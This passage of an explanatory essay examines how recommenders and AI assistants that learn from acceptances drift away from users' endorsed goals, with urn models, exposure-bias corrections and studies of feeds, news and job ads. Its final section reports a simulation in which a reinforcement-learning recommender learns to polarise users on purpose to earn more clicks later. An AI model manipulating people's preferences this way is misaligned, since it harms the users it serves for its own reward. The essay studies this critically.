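Now let each goal's weight be its running count of acceptances, starting from 10 each. For thrift to gain a point, the assistant has to show a thrifty suggestion and Ana has to accept it. Write $T$ and $C$ for the two counts. On average, one suggestion adds

$$\Delta T = 0.2 \cdot \frac{T}{T+C}, \qquad \Delta C = 0.6 \cdot \frac{C}{T+C}$$

Dividing one by the other removes the common denominator and leaves an equation that is easy to solve:

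$$\frac{dT}{dC} = \frac{1}{3} \cdot \frac{T}{C} \quad\Rightarrow\quad T = 10\left(\frac{C}{10}\right)^{1/3}$$

So thrift's count grows as the cube root of convenience's.

| Suggestions so far | Convenience count | Thrift count | Thrift's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| about 210 | 100 | 22 | 18% |
| about 1,830 | 1,000 | 46 | 4% |
| about 17,100 | 10,000 | 100 | 1% |

At five suggestions a day, thrift's weight falls to 18% in six weeks and 4% in a year, but takes more than nine years to fall to 1%. Ana's refusals lower thrift's weight in two ways, because she is less likely to accept a cheap option when she sees one, and the assistant then shows her fewer of them.

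These figures are averages. Mathematicians call the random version an urn model. The assistant draws a ball, makes a suggestion of that colour, and adds another ball of the same colour if Ana accepts. May and Flournoy (2009), in *Asymptotics in response-adaptive designs generated by a two-color, randomly reinforced urn*, prove that the number of draws of the weaker colour grows as a power of the total number of draws, with an exponent equal to the ratio of the two success rates (here one third). Although the exponent is fixed, the multiplier is random, so two people with exactly Ana's habits could have quite different thrift counts a year later.

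May and Flournoy had clinical trials in mind, where the colours are treatments and a good response adds balls. Over time nearly every patient gets the better treatment, which is an ethical advantage of the design. Ana's assistant applies the same arithmetic to her goals, with an acceptance in place of a good response. But while a doctor wants the worse treatment to disappear, Ana doesn't want to lose thrift as a goal.

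If Ana accepted both kinds of suggestion equally often, the model would become a *Pólya urn*, in which every ball drawn goes back with one more of its colour. The shares would settle at a random level, because the first few acceptances move them a lot, later ones hardly move them, and the model has no tendency to return them to half. Starting from 10 balls each, thrift's final share follows a Beta(10, 10) distribution, which is bell-shaped around 50%, and roughly a third of users would end up below 39% or above 61%. Starting from one ball each, every final share is equally likely, so one user in five would end up with thrift below 20% despite liking both goals equally.

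In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017), Ensign, Friedler and colleagues found the same structure in software that sends police to districts in proportion to the crime recorded there. Officers discover crime only where they go, so patrols generate the records that justify more patrols. Ensign and colleagues prove that if a visit uncovers a crime 10% of the time in one district and 11% in the other, the second district eventually gets all the patrols. With a gap this small, the shift is extremely slow. If each district starts with ten records, the formula above implies that the second would need about 300 billion before the first's share fell to 10%. Larger gaps have practical effects. In a simulation based on data from Oakland, all the police ended up in one of two districts that should have split them 57 to 43.

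That simulation also gave each old record a 1% chance of disappearing every round. Forgetting preserves thrift under the compounding rule but speeds up its decline under the counting rule, because most of the acceptances that replace the lost ones are for convenient options. If each of Ana's old acceptances had a 1% chance of expiring with every new suggestion, thrift's count would almost certainly fall to zero within the year, and the assistant would never show her a cheap option again.

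Two changes would stop the decline before it reaches zero. One is to let exposure grow more slowly than the count. *The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth* (Franchini, 2025) reviews recommendation models in which the chance of the next click depends on the count raised to a power $q$. When two items are otherwise equal, their shares balance if $q$ is below 1, and one item eventually gets every click if $q$ is above 1. In Ana's case, thrift would settle at 10% if the assistant showed suggestions in proportion to the square root of the counts ($q = 1/2$).

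The other change is to use evidence that doesn't depend on what the assistant shows. Ensign and colleagues model this with crimes that residents report. Ana's equivalent would be searching for cheap options unprompted. If the assistant gave these searches the same weight as accepted suggestions, and the searches reflected the same 20% and 60% rates, their formula would put thrift's long-run share at about 18%. The independent evidence stops the runaway decline, but thrift's share is still below the 25% that the acceptance rates alone would justify.

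### Exposure bias and how to correct it

The counting rule is subject to *exposure bias*. De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026) explain in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* that users can respond only to items they see, so a missing response may reflect a lack of exposure rather than a lack of interest. The bias is also hard to detect. *Reducing Popularity Influence by Addressing Position Bias* (2024) describes a feedback loop that makes past rankings look more in line with users' preferences than they were.

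The standard correction is *inverse-propensity weighting*, which divides each acceptance by its propensity, the probability that the assistant would show a suggestion of that kind. Suppose the assistant makes 100 suggestions, 90 convenient and 10 thrifty, and Ana accepts 54 and 2 of them. By raw count, thrifty suggestions make up 2 of 56 acceptances, or under 4%. After the correction, the convenient acceptances count as 54/0.9 = 60 and the thrifty ones as 2/0.1 = 20, so thrift's share is 20 out of 80, or 25%.

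In general, for $n$ suggestions, the estimated acceptance rate for goal $g$ is

$$\hat{a}_g = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i \in A_g} \frac{1}{P_i(g)}$$

where $A_g$ is the set of accepted suggestions that serve the goal and $P_i(g)$ is the probability that suggestion $i$ would serve it. The estimate is right on average because the two probabilities cancel. If thrift has a 10% chance of appearing, its acceptances turn up a tenth as often as they would with constant exposure, and each one counts ten times. Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016), in *Recommendations as Treatments*, who brought the method to rating prediction, compare showing someone an item to giving a patient a drug: in both cases the researcher wants to know what would have happened to the people who didn't get it.

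Schnabel and colleagues tested the method on two real datasets. One had over 300,000 ratings of songs that Yahoo users had picked for themselves, plus a test set of ratings for randomly chosen songs. The weighting cut the mean squared error of predicted ratings from 1.89 to 0.99. The other had ratings from 290 people shopping for a coat in a mock online store, and there the error fell only from 1.20 to 1.09. In both cases the bias came mainly from users choosing what to rate, so the researchers had to estimate the propensities. An assistant can record them instead, because it sets the probabilities itself.

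The correction also works when a system repeatedly retrains on its users' responses. *Correcting Exposure Bias for Link Recommendation* (2021) simulates a recommender of academic papers that does this. Without the weights, it recommended fewer and fewer papers from outside the user's own field, but the share stayed stable when the weights were used. Ensign and colleagues get a similar result by discarding data. If police go to a district 90% of the time, the software discards 90% of the crimes they discover there.

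It has two weaknesses, and both are worst for a goal that has already declined. First, the assistant has to keep showing the goal at least occasionally, because no weight can correct for a probability of zero. Second, the estimate becomes very noisy when exposure is low. Suppose thrift's exposure has fallen to 1% and Ana's true acceptance rate for thrifty suggestions is 20%. In about 82% of batches of 100 suggestions, she will accept nothing thrifty, and the estimated rate will be zero. In the rest, each thrifty acceptance counts as 100, so the estimate will be 100% or more.

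Schnabel and colleagues note that overstating very small propensities can be worthwhile because it makes the estimate steadier, though it adds some bias. Here, that bias would understate thrift's weight. If the assistant treated a 1% exposure as 5%, it would estimate Ana's acceptance rate at 4% on average instead of 20%, and thrift's weight would drop from 25% to about 6%.

### Why the corrected rule stops at 25%

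With enough data, the corrected rule settles at 0.2/(0.2 + 0.6), or 25%, wherever it starts. An unlucky first month or a long spell of seeing only the fast shop no longer affects where it settles. But Ana endorses the two goals equally, so the recorded weight is still only half of the 50% it should be.

The remaining error comes from treating an acceptance as the user's judgement of the suggestion. *To Model or to Intervene* (2019) describes the model behind the version for search results, where people mostly look at the top of the list. In that model, a user sees a document with some probability and clicks if they judge it relevant. Dividing the click rate by the probability of seeing the document leaves the probability that they judge it relevant. For Ana, the same correction leaves how often she accepts a thrifty suggestion when she sees one. The tired Wednesdays and the one-tap button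 still affect that rate, and it would be the same if she had seen every cheap option in the city.

Ensign and colleagues face the same limit. Their correction recovers the true crime rates because they assume that the crimes officers discover track the crimes that happen, and they warn that their solutions might not work without this assumption. The equivalent assumption about Ana is that her acceptances track what she endorses, and the evidence on saving and privacy casts doubt on it.

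In principle, the assistant could make a second correction of the same kind. If Ana is only a third as likely to act on thrift as on convenience when she endorses both equally, tripling her thrifty acceptances would bring thrift back to 50%. The first correction relies on how often the assistant showed cheap options, which it can look up. But no log contains the one-third figure, so it has to come from asking Ana or from an assumption about her mistakes, for the reasons Armstrong and Mindermann give.

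### When Ana responds to what she sees

So far Ana's habits have stayed fixed. Suppose instead that she gets used to whatever she sees. Let her acceptance rate for thrifty suggestions be 0.4 times thrift's share of what the assistant shows, while her rate for convenient ones stays at 60%. At the start thrift has half the share, so the rate is 20%, as before. In each round the assistant measures her current rates perfectly, applies the corrected rule and uses the new weights as the new shares:

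$$s_{\text{next}} = \frac{0.4s}{0.4s + 0.6}$$

Thrift's share falls from 50% to 25%, 14%, 9%, then 5%, and continues towards zero. Eventually it loses about a third of what remains each round.

The rule that held thrift at 25% now lets it vanish, and the assistant makes no measurement error along the way. (Ana might still say on Sunday that thrift matters as much as ever, in which case her habits have changed and her endorsed goal hasn't.)

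Thrift's decline to zero depends on the assumption that Ana's acceptance rate for cheap options also falls to zero as they disappear. If she still accepted some of them, the decline would stop. For example, with an acceptance rate of 5% plus 0.3 times thrift's share, which is also 20% at the start, thrift would settle at about 13%. Thrift would also survive if her acceptance rate rose steeply enough with its share. If the rate is $k$ times the share, thrift settles at $1 - 0.6/k$ whenever $k$ is above 0.6. This means that if Ana saw only cheap options, she would have to accept them more often than she accepts convenient ones.

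Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath (2025), in *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users*, reach a related result with a more realistic learner. Their recommender is a *bandit*, an algorithm that gets feedback only on what it chooses to show, and so has to balance trying things out against repeating what has worked. The user's preferences move a little towards each recommended item, by steps that shrink over time, but the algorithm treats them as fixed. Lankireddy and colleagues show that whenever the system settles, the algorithm's estimate matches the user's preferences. Where those preferences settle depends on how strongly the algorithm exploits what it has learned. If it recommends everything equally often, every user's preferences end up at the average of all the items. If it always recommends the apparent favourite, a user can end up attached to a single item, and which item depends partly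 on their initial preferences.

De Pasquale and colleagues give a starker example. A user's interest in a topic lies between 0 and 1 and moves part of the way towards whatever the system shows. The system shows 1 to anyone above 0.5 and 0 to everyone else, so a user who starts at 0.51 drifts to 1 and one who starts at 0.49 drifts to 0. If a fifth of the recommendations are random, users no longer reach the extremes and instead stay near 0.9 or 0.1 on average. In this model the random items reduce engagement somewhat, because engagement depends only on how well items match the user's current interest.

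### Interest as a dynamical system

In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) study the general conditions under which such a loop escalates without limit. (A different Jiang led the work on PersonaMem-v3.) The 2019 paper represents a user's interest in item $a$ at time $t$ by a number $\mu_t(a)$, which is positive for liking and negative for disliking. The user's response to a recommendation updates the recommender's model and can also change the user's interest.

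Jiang and colleagues use two popular terms to distinguish these effects. In an *echo chamber*, repeated exposure reinforces a user's interest, upwards or downwards. In a *filter bubble*, the recommender selects limited content to show. Under the counting rule, Ana was in a filter bubble but not an echo chamber, since she saw fewer cheap options but her response to them never changed. Once what she sees starts to change her response, she is in both.

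They call interest *degenerate* when it moves arbitrarily far from where it began. There are two versions:

$$\text{weak: } \limsup_{t\to\infty} \lVert \mu_t - \mu_0 \rVert = \infty \qquad\qquad \text{strong: } \lim_{t\to\infty} \lVert \mu_t - \mu_0 \rVert = \infty$$

Degeneracy is weak if interest's swings away from its starting point eventually exceed any limit, even if it keeps coming back. Under strong degeneracy, interest eventually moves away permanently.

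The theorems concern an item that the system keeps showing forever. Interest in the item degenerates weakly if it has a threshold above which another showing always has a chance of raising it and below which another showing always has a chance of lowering it (along with a technical continuity condition). It degenerates strongly if, also, each change is limited in size and interest far from the threshold moves further away on average by at least some fixed amount. When these conditions hold, the recommender can control only how fast interest degenerates, unless it stops showing the item after a finite number of times.

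Jiang and colleagues describe the conditions as very mild, but the condition for strong degeneracy rules out boredom, which is common. In their simplest version, interest follows $\mu_{t+1} = (1+k)\mu_t + b$. If $k$ is positive, interest generally grows exponentially, either up or down. If $k$ is between −2 and 0, interest settles at $-b/k$ however often the item appears. Someone who tires of the fast shop after a month has a negative $k$, so her interest in it doesn't keep growing.

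In the simulations, the probability of a click is $1/(1+e^{-\mu})$, where $\mu$ is the user's interest. A click adds a small amount $\delta$ to the interest and a refusal subtracts it. Ana accepts 20% of thrifty suggestions, which corresponds to an interest of about −1.4. If $\delta$ is positive, each showing lowers her interest by $0.6\delta$ on average, because she refuses four cheap options for each one she accepts. Showing her more cheap options therefore lowers her interest faster, whereas under the earlier assumption it would have revived her thrift, which faded because she saw too little of it. We can't tell from the algebra which assumption is right, which is a good reason to look at experiments on real users before choosing a remedy.

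The simulated user faced 100 items, five at a time, for 5,000 steps. The value of $\delta$ varied by item and could be negative, in which case a click reduced interest. Jiang and colleagues compared five recommenders, listed here from the fastest degeneration to the slowest:

- An "optimal oracle" knew which interests clicks would raise fastest, and always showed those items.
- An ordinary oracle knew the user's current interests exactly and showed the top five.
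- Thompson sampling, a bandit method, drew a plausible click rate for each item from what it had learned so far and showed the items with the highest draws.
- UCB, another bandit method, gave a bonus to items it had seldom tried.
- The last recommender chose at random.

With every recommender except the random one, both the items shown and the user's strongest interests quickly narrowed to about five. Oracles, which knew the user perfectly, caused worse degeneration than recommenders that learned by trial and error. Adding a little noise to the ordinary oracle sped up degeneration because it helped the oracle find, by chance, the items whose appeal grew fastest, but adding more noise slowed degeneration down.

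The best remedies in the paper were continual random exploration and a steady supply of new items. When the pool of items grew in proportion to time, the random recommender and both bandits stopped degenerating, though the oracles did not. With enough new items, a system doesn't have to keep showing the same ones. That can work for songs or news articles, but it is much less useful for goals, because Ana has only three and can't keep replacing a goal like thrift with a new one.

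## Do rankings learned from behaviour neglect what people say they want?

Social media feeds are a good place to test these models against real systems, because companies have ranked feeds by behaviour for years and researchers can ask users what they think of the results. Similar experiments exist for news articles and job adverts. All of them compare what a ranking shows people with what they say they want, which is a separate question from whether the ranking changes them.

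### Twitter's ranking and what its users wanted

In April 2023, Twitter ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, including replies, retweets and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) audited the ranking in February 2023 with 806 American users. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter would have shown each person, and the researchers fetched the ten newest tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants went through both sets in random order and reported, for each tweet, the author's emotions, their own emotions, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. For political tweets, they also judged how partisan the tweet was and whether its author expressed animosity towards the opposing political side (the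 out-group).

The chronological list reflects people's own choice of whom to follow, so comparing the two lists helps to isolate what the ranking adds.

| Outcome | Engagement ranking compared with chronological order (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader, all tweets | +0.27 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
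| Animosity towards the out-group | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the out-group | −0.17 |
| Wanted to see tweets like this, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanted to see tweets like this, political tweets | −0.18 |

As a rough guide, a difference of 0.47 means that a random tweet from the ranked list is angrier than a random one from the chronological list about 63% of the time.

Across all tweets, the ranking did not neglect what people said they wanted. Users liked its choices slightly more than the newest tweets, and it made them a little happier as well as angrier. But a gain of 0.06 over no ranking at all is tiny for a system that personalises every feed. For political tweets, the ranking did worse than no ranking. In Twitter's own experiments, people had spent more time on the platform with the engagement ranking, so a company that looked only at usage would have seen an improvement. An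 average over all tweets would also have hidden the problem with politics. Similarly, Ana could be happy with her assistant's suggestions overall while it served one of her goals badly.

Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed based on stated preferences. They scored each person's roughly twenty tweets 1, 0 or −1, depending on whether the person wanted more like it, and kept the top ten. This feed was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than Twitter's. But it was less partisan almost entirely because it had fewer tweets from the other side, and less hostile because it had fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in Twitter's feed. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without such attacks, hostility fell sharply without people seeing more tweets from their own side.

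This part of the study was exploratory, and the engagement ranking had already picked about half of the twenty tweets. The audit also covered only one point in time, so it shows a gap between the ranking and users' stated preferences, but not whether the gap was growing, as it would under record drift.

### Feeds built around people's values

In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) studied Americans aged 18 to 24. Participants had one minute to scroll through a mock feed of eight posts and interact with it as they normally would. They then divided ten coins among eight different posts of the same types, according to how much similar content they wanted in their ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to reliable sources than to unreliable ones, but hadn't engaged with reliable sources any more in the mock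 feed.

In a later interview, each participant chose one of three fictional users, such as a young conservative or an undecided 18-year-old, and arranged an ideal news feed for that person from 15 posts. Kim and colleagues compared these feeds with a ranking of the same posts by total engagement, using rank-biased overlap, a similarity measure that gives most weight to the top of the list. The curated feeds resembled the engagement ranking less than randomly ordered feeds did, by 0.67 standard deviations. Posts near the top of one order therefore tended to be lower in the other.

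That result comes from 20 people, after the researchers had excluded four others who showed no gap between what they engaged with and what they said they wanted. The posts were also deliberately drawn from both fact-checkers and conspiracy sites, which makes a clash between quality and popularity more likely than in an ordinary feed. Four of the 20 curated posts much as an engagement algorithm would. Two of them did so on purpose, one reasoning that a company wants people to stay on its website. The other two couldn't tell which sources were reliable.

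A larger project used people's own feeds. Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, started from a psychological theory that sorts human values into 19 types, such as caring, tradition and achievement. A language model scored every tweet from 0 to 6 on how strongly it expressed each value. Users gave each value a weight between −1 and 1, and the system sorted tweets by

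$$\text{score}_i = \sum_{k=1}^{19} w_k v_{ik}$$

where $w_k$ is the user's weight on value $k$ and $v_{ik}$ is how strongly tweet $i$ expresses it. These are goal weights in the plainest sense, since the user sets them and no acceptance signal changes them.

In the first experiment, 141 people filled in a questionnaire about their values, then saw two unlabelled versions of their own feed, one ranked by a value they had rated highly and one by Twitter. They correctly identified which was which 76.1% of the time. In the second experiment, 250 people set the weights themselves with sliders. They recognised the resulting feed 72.6% of the time if they had moved one slider, and 61.5% if they had moved more than one.

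For the 47 people who could move all 19 sliders, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues measured how closely the ranking produced by their chosen values agreed with Twitter's. The average correlation was 0.06, on a scale where 1 means the same order and −1 means the reverse. At that level, the two rankings would agree on which of two randomly chosen tweets should come first about 53% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. All of these tweets had passed Twitter's engagement filter, so the comparison doesn't cover the tweets that the filter removed.

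It also doesn't establish that Twitter served these people badly. Someone may care deeply about equality and still want to read about football, and the experiments tested whether people could recognise a value-based feed, not whether they preferred it. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) did test preference, and found that 48% of participants preferred a feed built from an interview about what they wanted, 29% preferred the baseline feed, and 23% had no preference. When people stated their wishes through a structured manual method, 33% preferred the new feed and 28% the baseline, a difference that could easily be chance. Asking people what they want can improve a feed, but the benefit seems to depend on the method used to ask them.

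### Actual and ideal preferences

The most direct test, *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues, 2023), randomly assigned people to either actual or ideal preferences. The researchers first showed 898 people 52 posts of news articles. Participants rated on a 100-point scale how much they "ACTUALLY" wanted to read each article and how much they would "IDEALLY" want to. They also rated how likely they were to read it now and to save it for later. The researchers used these answers to train models that predict someone's actual and ideal preferences for ten of the articles from their read-now and save-for-later ratings of the other 42.

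In the main experiment, 6,488 new participants rated the 42 articles. Each then received one recommendation from the remaining ten: the article they would actually want most, the one they would ideally want most, or a random one. The system inferred participants' ideals from their ratings, so nobody had to describe them. These ratings resemble ordinary acceptance signals, but they were answers on a slider, not real clicks or saves. Saving an article helps distinguish the two kinds of preference, perhaps because it is a choice made ahead of time.

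Both kinds of personal recommendation beat random ones on every measure. Khambatta and colleagues compared the two kinds using the 2,504 people for whom the two models would have picked different articles. The answers below are on a seven-point scale, except in the first and last rows.

| Measure | Actual preferences | Ideal preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
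| Felt better off after reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt their time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Thought the company had their best interest at heart | 3.43 | 4.00 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |
| Would pay per month | $1.84 | $2.19 |

Everyone had to read the recommended article, whether or not they had chosen to. Otherwise, only people already willing to read the ideal recommendations would have judged them.

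Suppose a system applied the counting rule to two kinds of article with these click rates, 52% and 40%, starting from ten acceptances each. By the time the first kind had 1,000 acceptances, the second kind's share would have fallen from half to about 26%. Under the corrected rule, which allows for how often each kind is shown, that share would settle at 43%. Neither rule would take into account that the second kind left readers feeling better off.

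The ideal recommendations were only slightly less appealing in the moment. In the training data, when the two models disagreed, the article chosen for ideal preferences scored 4 points lower on how much people actually wanted to read it and 15 points higher on how much they ideally wanted to. But the researchers had picked the ten articles partly because their two ratings were far apart. On an ordinary news site, the models would presumably agree more often, and changing the objective would matter less.

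### When stated criteria did worse

Following people's stated preferences doesn't always serve them better. In *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get*, Bied, Caillou and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments with the French public employment service, which emailed invitations to 102,314 job seekers in March 2022 and 150,000 in June 2023. Of these, 18,947 and 30,973 took part, respectively. Each participant received ten vacancies chosen by a randomly assigned algorithm. There was no control group without recommendations, so the experiments only compare the algorithms with each other.

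One algorithm scored vacancies by how well they matched a person's profile and stated search criteria, including occupation, lowest acceptable wage and travel distance. Another was trained on past hires to predict who would get which job. On average, the second algorithm's top vacancy ranked 2,027th under the first.

In the first experiment, the algorithm based on search criteria received the lowest ratings, the fewest clicks (4.2% of the vacancies shown) and the fewest applications (0.45%). A hybrid that kept the half of the vacancies with the best hiring scores and sorted them by the search criteria received the highest ratings and the most clicks. In the second experiment, two new algorithms drew about twice as many applications as the one based on search criteria. One had learned from past applications. The other predicted hires, but used the search criteria and predicted applications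 as inputs.

More applications don't necessarily mean better-served job seekers, since people can apply for jobs they won't get. Bied and colleagues therefore estimated how much it is worth to a person to see a vacancy. In their model, this value is proportional to

$$\Gamma = p \times \left[-\ln(1 - p_a)\right]$$

where $p_a$ is the chance that the person applies and $p$ is the chance that an application succeeds. The term in brackets combines the chance of applying with the expected gain from a job the person thought worth applying for. Suppose someone has a 10% chance of applying for job A and a 5% chance of applying for job B, but an application would succeed 2% of the time for A and 6% of the time for B. A ranking by applications puts A first, although B is worth nearly half as much again. In practice this problem turned out to be modest. The algorithm trained on applications came fairly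 near the best possible list by this measure, and the one that also predicted hires came very close.

This is good evidence that behaviour can be a better guide than a form. It is weaker evidence against relying on endorsed goals, partly because the form was crude. The employment service set the weight of each criterion, giving 33% each to occupation and skills, under 7% to the wage and 0.3% to the type of contract. Someone who cared most about a permanent contract could say they wanted one, but the score would hardly change. Ana's assistant could likewise record her budget faithfully and then give it almost no weight.

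Applying for a job also takes more thought than watching a video or tapping to order dinner, so applications are probably closer to what people endorse than most acceptance signals. The measure of value can't detect when people fail to act on a goal they endorse, because in the model people apply exactly when it is worth their while. If someone keeps putting off applications for the career they say they want, the model assigns those jobs a lower value. Actual hires might have provided an independent check, but the first experiment led to only three, and the second to too few to tell most of the algorithms apart.

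### Do stated preferences flatter the speaker?

A sceptic could accept all these gaps but attribute them to the surveys, arguing that people say they want balanced reporting because it makes them look good, and that a feed that provided it would bore them. Answering this objection requires evidence of how people judged the results, and the studies differ in how much they collected.

| Study | How people expressed what they wanted | How the researchers checked the result |
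|---|---|---|
| Milli and colleagues | Said whether they wanted more tweets like each one | Nobody used the re-ranked feed |
| Kim and colleagues | Divided coins, then arranged a feed for a fictional user | Asked people to compare it with the engagement feed |
| Jahanbakhsh and colleagues | Filled in a questionnaire or moved sliders | Tested whether people recognised the feed |
| *Social Media Feed Elicitation* | Gave an interview or used a manual method | Asked which feed people preferred |
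| Khambatta and colleagues | Rated articles, from which a model inferred their ideals | Asked how people felt after reading, and what they would pay |
| Bied and colleagues | Gave search criteria to the employment service | Recorded ratings, clicks, applications and hires |

Only Khambatta and colleagues measured both satisfaction after reading and willingness to pay, and both measures are weaker than they sound. Participants named a monthly price before they had read the article, and nobody had to pay it. The difference was 35 cents, and the researchers capped answers at $15. Participants reported their satisfaction in a survey minutes after reading a single article. Someone who claims to want financial advice because it sounds responsible might claim to have benefited from it for the same reason.

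Still, people don't seem to have given these answers only to look good. The same people admitted that they enjoyed the ideal articles less. In the Twitter audit, users asked for a feed that kept the attacks on their opponents and dropped the attacks on themselves, which is unlikely to impress a researcher. Kim and colleagues tried to reduce the pressure to look good by having participants curate for a fictional user, but this may have introduced another bias, since people often have higher standards for what others should read than for what they read themselves.

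The sceptic has a stronger case about how long the benefit lasts. A reader who feels better off after one worthy article may feel differently after a month of them, and could leave for a more entertaining app. To find out, researchers would have to run the two kinds of recommendation side by side for months and see which service people keep, ideally when they are paying for it themselves.

### From feeds to thrift and privacy

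In these experiments, the closest test of thrift is one pair of articles in the study by Khambatta and colleagues. The model of ideal preferences was more likely to recommend personal finance tips than a story about a paternity scandal, while the model of actual preferences was more likely to recommend the scandal story. This suggests that a learner can neglect an interest in saving money just as it neglects an interest in serious news. But reading about saving takes two minutes and is not the same as saving money.

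Acting on thrift also takes more effort than reading about it. The ideal article was only slightly less tempting than its rival, whereas the cheap shop takes Ana an extra forty minutes. The gap in acceptance would probably be wider for her than 52% against 40%, so a learner would neglect thrift faster. It is less clear whether she would be glad afterwards if the assistant had pushed the cheap shop. She might be pleased with her bank balance or annoyed about her evening, and we can't infer which from people's feelings about news articles.

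Another difference between a feed and an assistant makes neglect more serious for the assistant. A feed has many slots, so a goal with 43% of the weight can still get four items out of ten. An assistant that orders dinner makes one choice. If it always serves the goal with the greatest weight, thrift gets nothing at 43%, just as it would at 4%. A modest error in the ranking can therefore become complete neglect when the assistant acts for Ana.

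The evidence applies less directly to privacy. The 19 values that Jahanbakhsh and colleagues used include neither thrift nor privacy. The nearest are "wealth", which they define as control of material and social resources, and "personal security", meaning safety in one's immediate surroundings. Ana could give both the maximum weight without telling the system to find her a bargain or hide her location. Their method also scores what a post expresses, and the text of a request to share location data expresses nothing about privacy, so an assistant would have to judge the consequences of accepting it. Participants had to install a browser extension that collected their feeds, and a language model then read the tweets. People who care most about privacy are the least likely to join a study like that, so its results may describe them poorly.

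## Do recommendation systems change what people want?

Suppose Ana accepted 20% of the money-saving suggestions she saw in January, but accepts only 5% a year later. The assistant may be finding her worse bargains, she may have got into the habit of ordering from the fast shop, or she may have stopped caring about money. Her clicks look the same in all three cases, but one of her endorsed goals has changed only in the third.

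*Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) argues that behaviour and preferences cause each other, because people do what they like and also come to like what they do. A change in clicks could therefore be the first stage of a change in values. To show that values have changed too, a study needs to measure them separately, run for long enough, and compare its participants with similar people who saw something else. An experiment that replaces a feed with a chronological one doesn't show what would have happened if people had never used the feed.

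### Simulated users

Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated communities of 100 users who pick one item per round from a ranked list. Each user picks the item with the highest value of

$$\text{rank}(i)^{-0.8} \times P_{ui}$$

where $P_{ui}$ is how much user $u$ expects to get from item $i$. An item worth 0.5 in first place beats an item worth 0.8 in second place, because the second item's score is only 0.8 × 0.57, or 0.46. The order changes what people choose, although their preferences stay fixed throughout the simulation.

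Chaney and colleagues measured *homogenisation*, or how alike users' choices become. They paired each user with the most similar other user and divided the number of items both had chosen by the number either had chosen. They compared the results with those of an ideal recommender that knew everyone's true preferences. When they trained the algorithms once, users' choices became slightly more alike than under the ideal recommender, and then the difference faded. When they retrained the algorithms every round on choices shaped by earlier recommendations, the difference kept growing without making users better off. The users who lost the most value tended to be those whose choices had converged the most.

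Four years later, Winecoff, Sun and colleagues (2021) described their attempt to reproduce this in *Simulation as Experiment*. It took months, and they misread one detail. They paired users by their true preferences, whereas Chaney and colleagues had paired them by the algorithm's current estimate of those preferences. This difference of one line of code out of hundreds led two of the main algorithms to make users *less* alike than the ideal recommender did.

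Both ways of pairing users are reasonable, but they measure different things. An algorithm recommends similar items to users it estimates to be similar, so pairing users by those estimates will probably show a lot of overlap. Pairing by true preferences gives stable pairs, and users who really are alike should make similar choices if the recommendations are good. The critique doesn't overturn the whole result, because Chaney and colleagues also paired users at random, which requires no estimate of similarity. They again found that every recommender except the random one made users' choices more alike than the ideal recommender did.

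For Ana, it matters more whether her own choices narrow than whether they come to resemble her neighbour's. The two can move in opposite directions. In another simulation that Winecoff and colleagues discuss, recommendations stopped each user's choices from narrowing but made different users more alike. Winecoff and colleagues also describe the original finding as a homogenisation of user "preferences", which can't be right, because preferences in the original simulation never change.

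### A recommender that benefits from changing people

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) describes a simulation in which users' preferences change and the recommender learns to exploit this. Reinforcement learning trains an algorithm to maximise its total reward over a series of actions, so a recommender trained this way may accept fewer clicks now to get more later. One way to get more later is to make the user more predictable, which Kasirzadeh and Evans call *user tampering*. Under their definition, a recommender exploits user tampering if it has learned to make different recommendations from those it would have learned to make if recommendations couldn't affect users' later preferences.

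The simulated recommender offers each user 30 political articles, one at a time, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "strong left" user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on a centrist or a right-wing one. Showing this user a right-wing article raises their chance of clicking on left-wing articles afterwards, up to a maximum of 75%.

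Tampering can increase total clicks, but an algorithm has to look far enough ahead to favor it. Suppose, for illustration, that each right-wing article multiplies the chance of a click on a left-wing article by 1.1. With a starting chance of 0.4, thirty left-wing articles would get 12 clicks on average. If the algorithm showed seven right-wing articles first, those would get only 0.7 clicks, but they would raise the chance of a click on a left-wing article to its maximum. The remaining 23 articles would then get about 17 clicks, for a total of about 18. With only ten articles to offer, starting with the same seven would get about 3 clicks instead of 4.

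The trained recommender spent roughly the first quarter of the session identifying which side a user was on. It showed left-wing users mostly right-wing content in the next quarter, then switched to left-wing content. It did the reverse for right-wing users, and it used the same strategy on users who were not part of its training. It gave centrists, who could not be polarised in the simulation, content they already liked.

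Kasirzadeh and Evans built the polarising effect into their simulation, basing it loosely on research into social media, so we can't infer from the result whether real feeds polarise people. The simulation does show that if recommendations can change people in a way that increases clicks, an algorithm rewarded for long-run clicks may learn to change them in that way without anyone intending it. The recommender gained little from doing so. A crude alternative, which recommended at random for ten rounds and then stuck to whichever source had done best, earned similar rewards.

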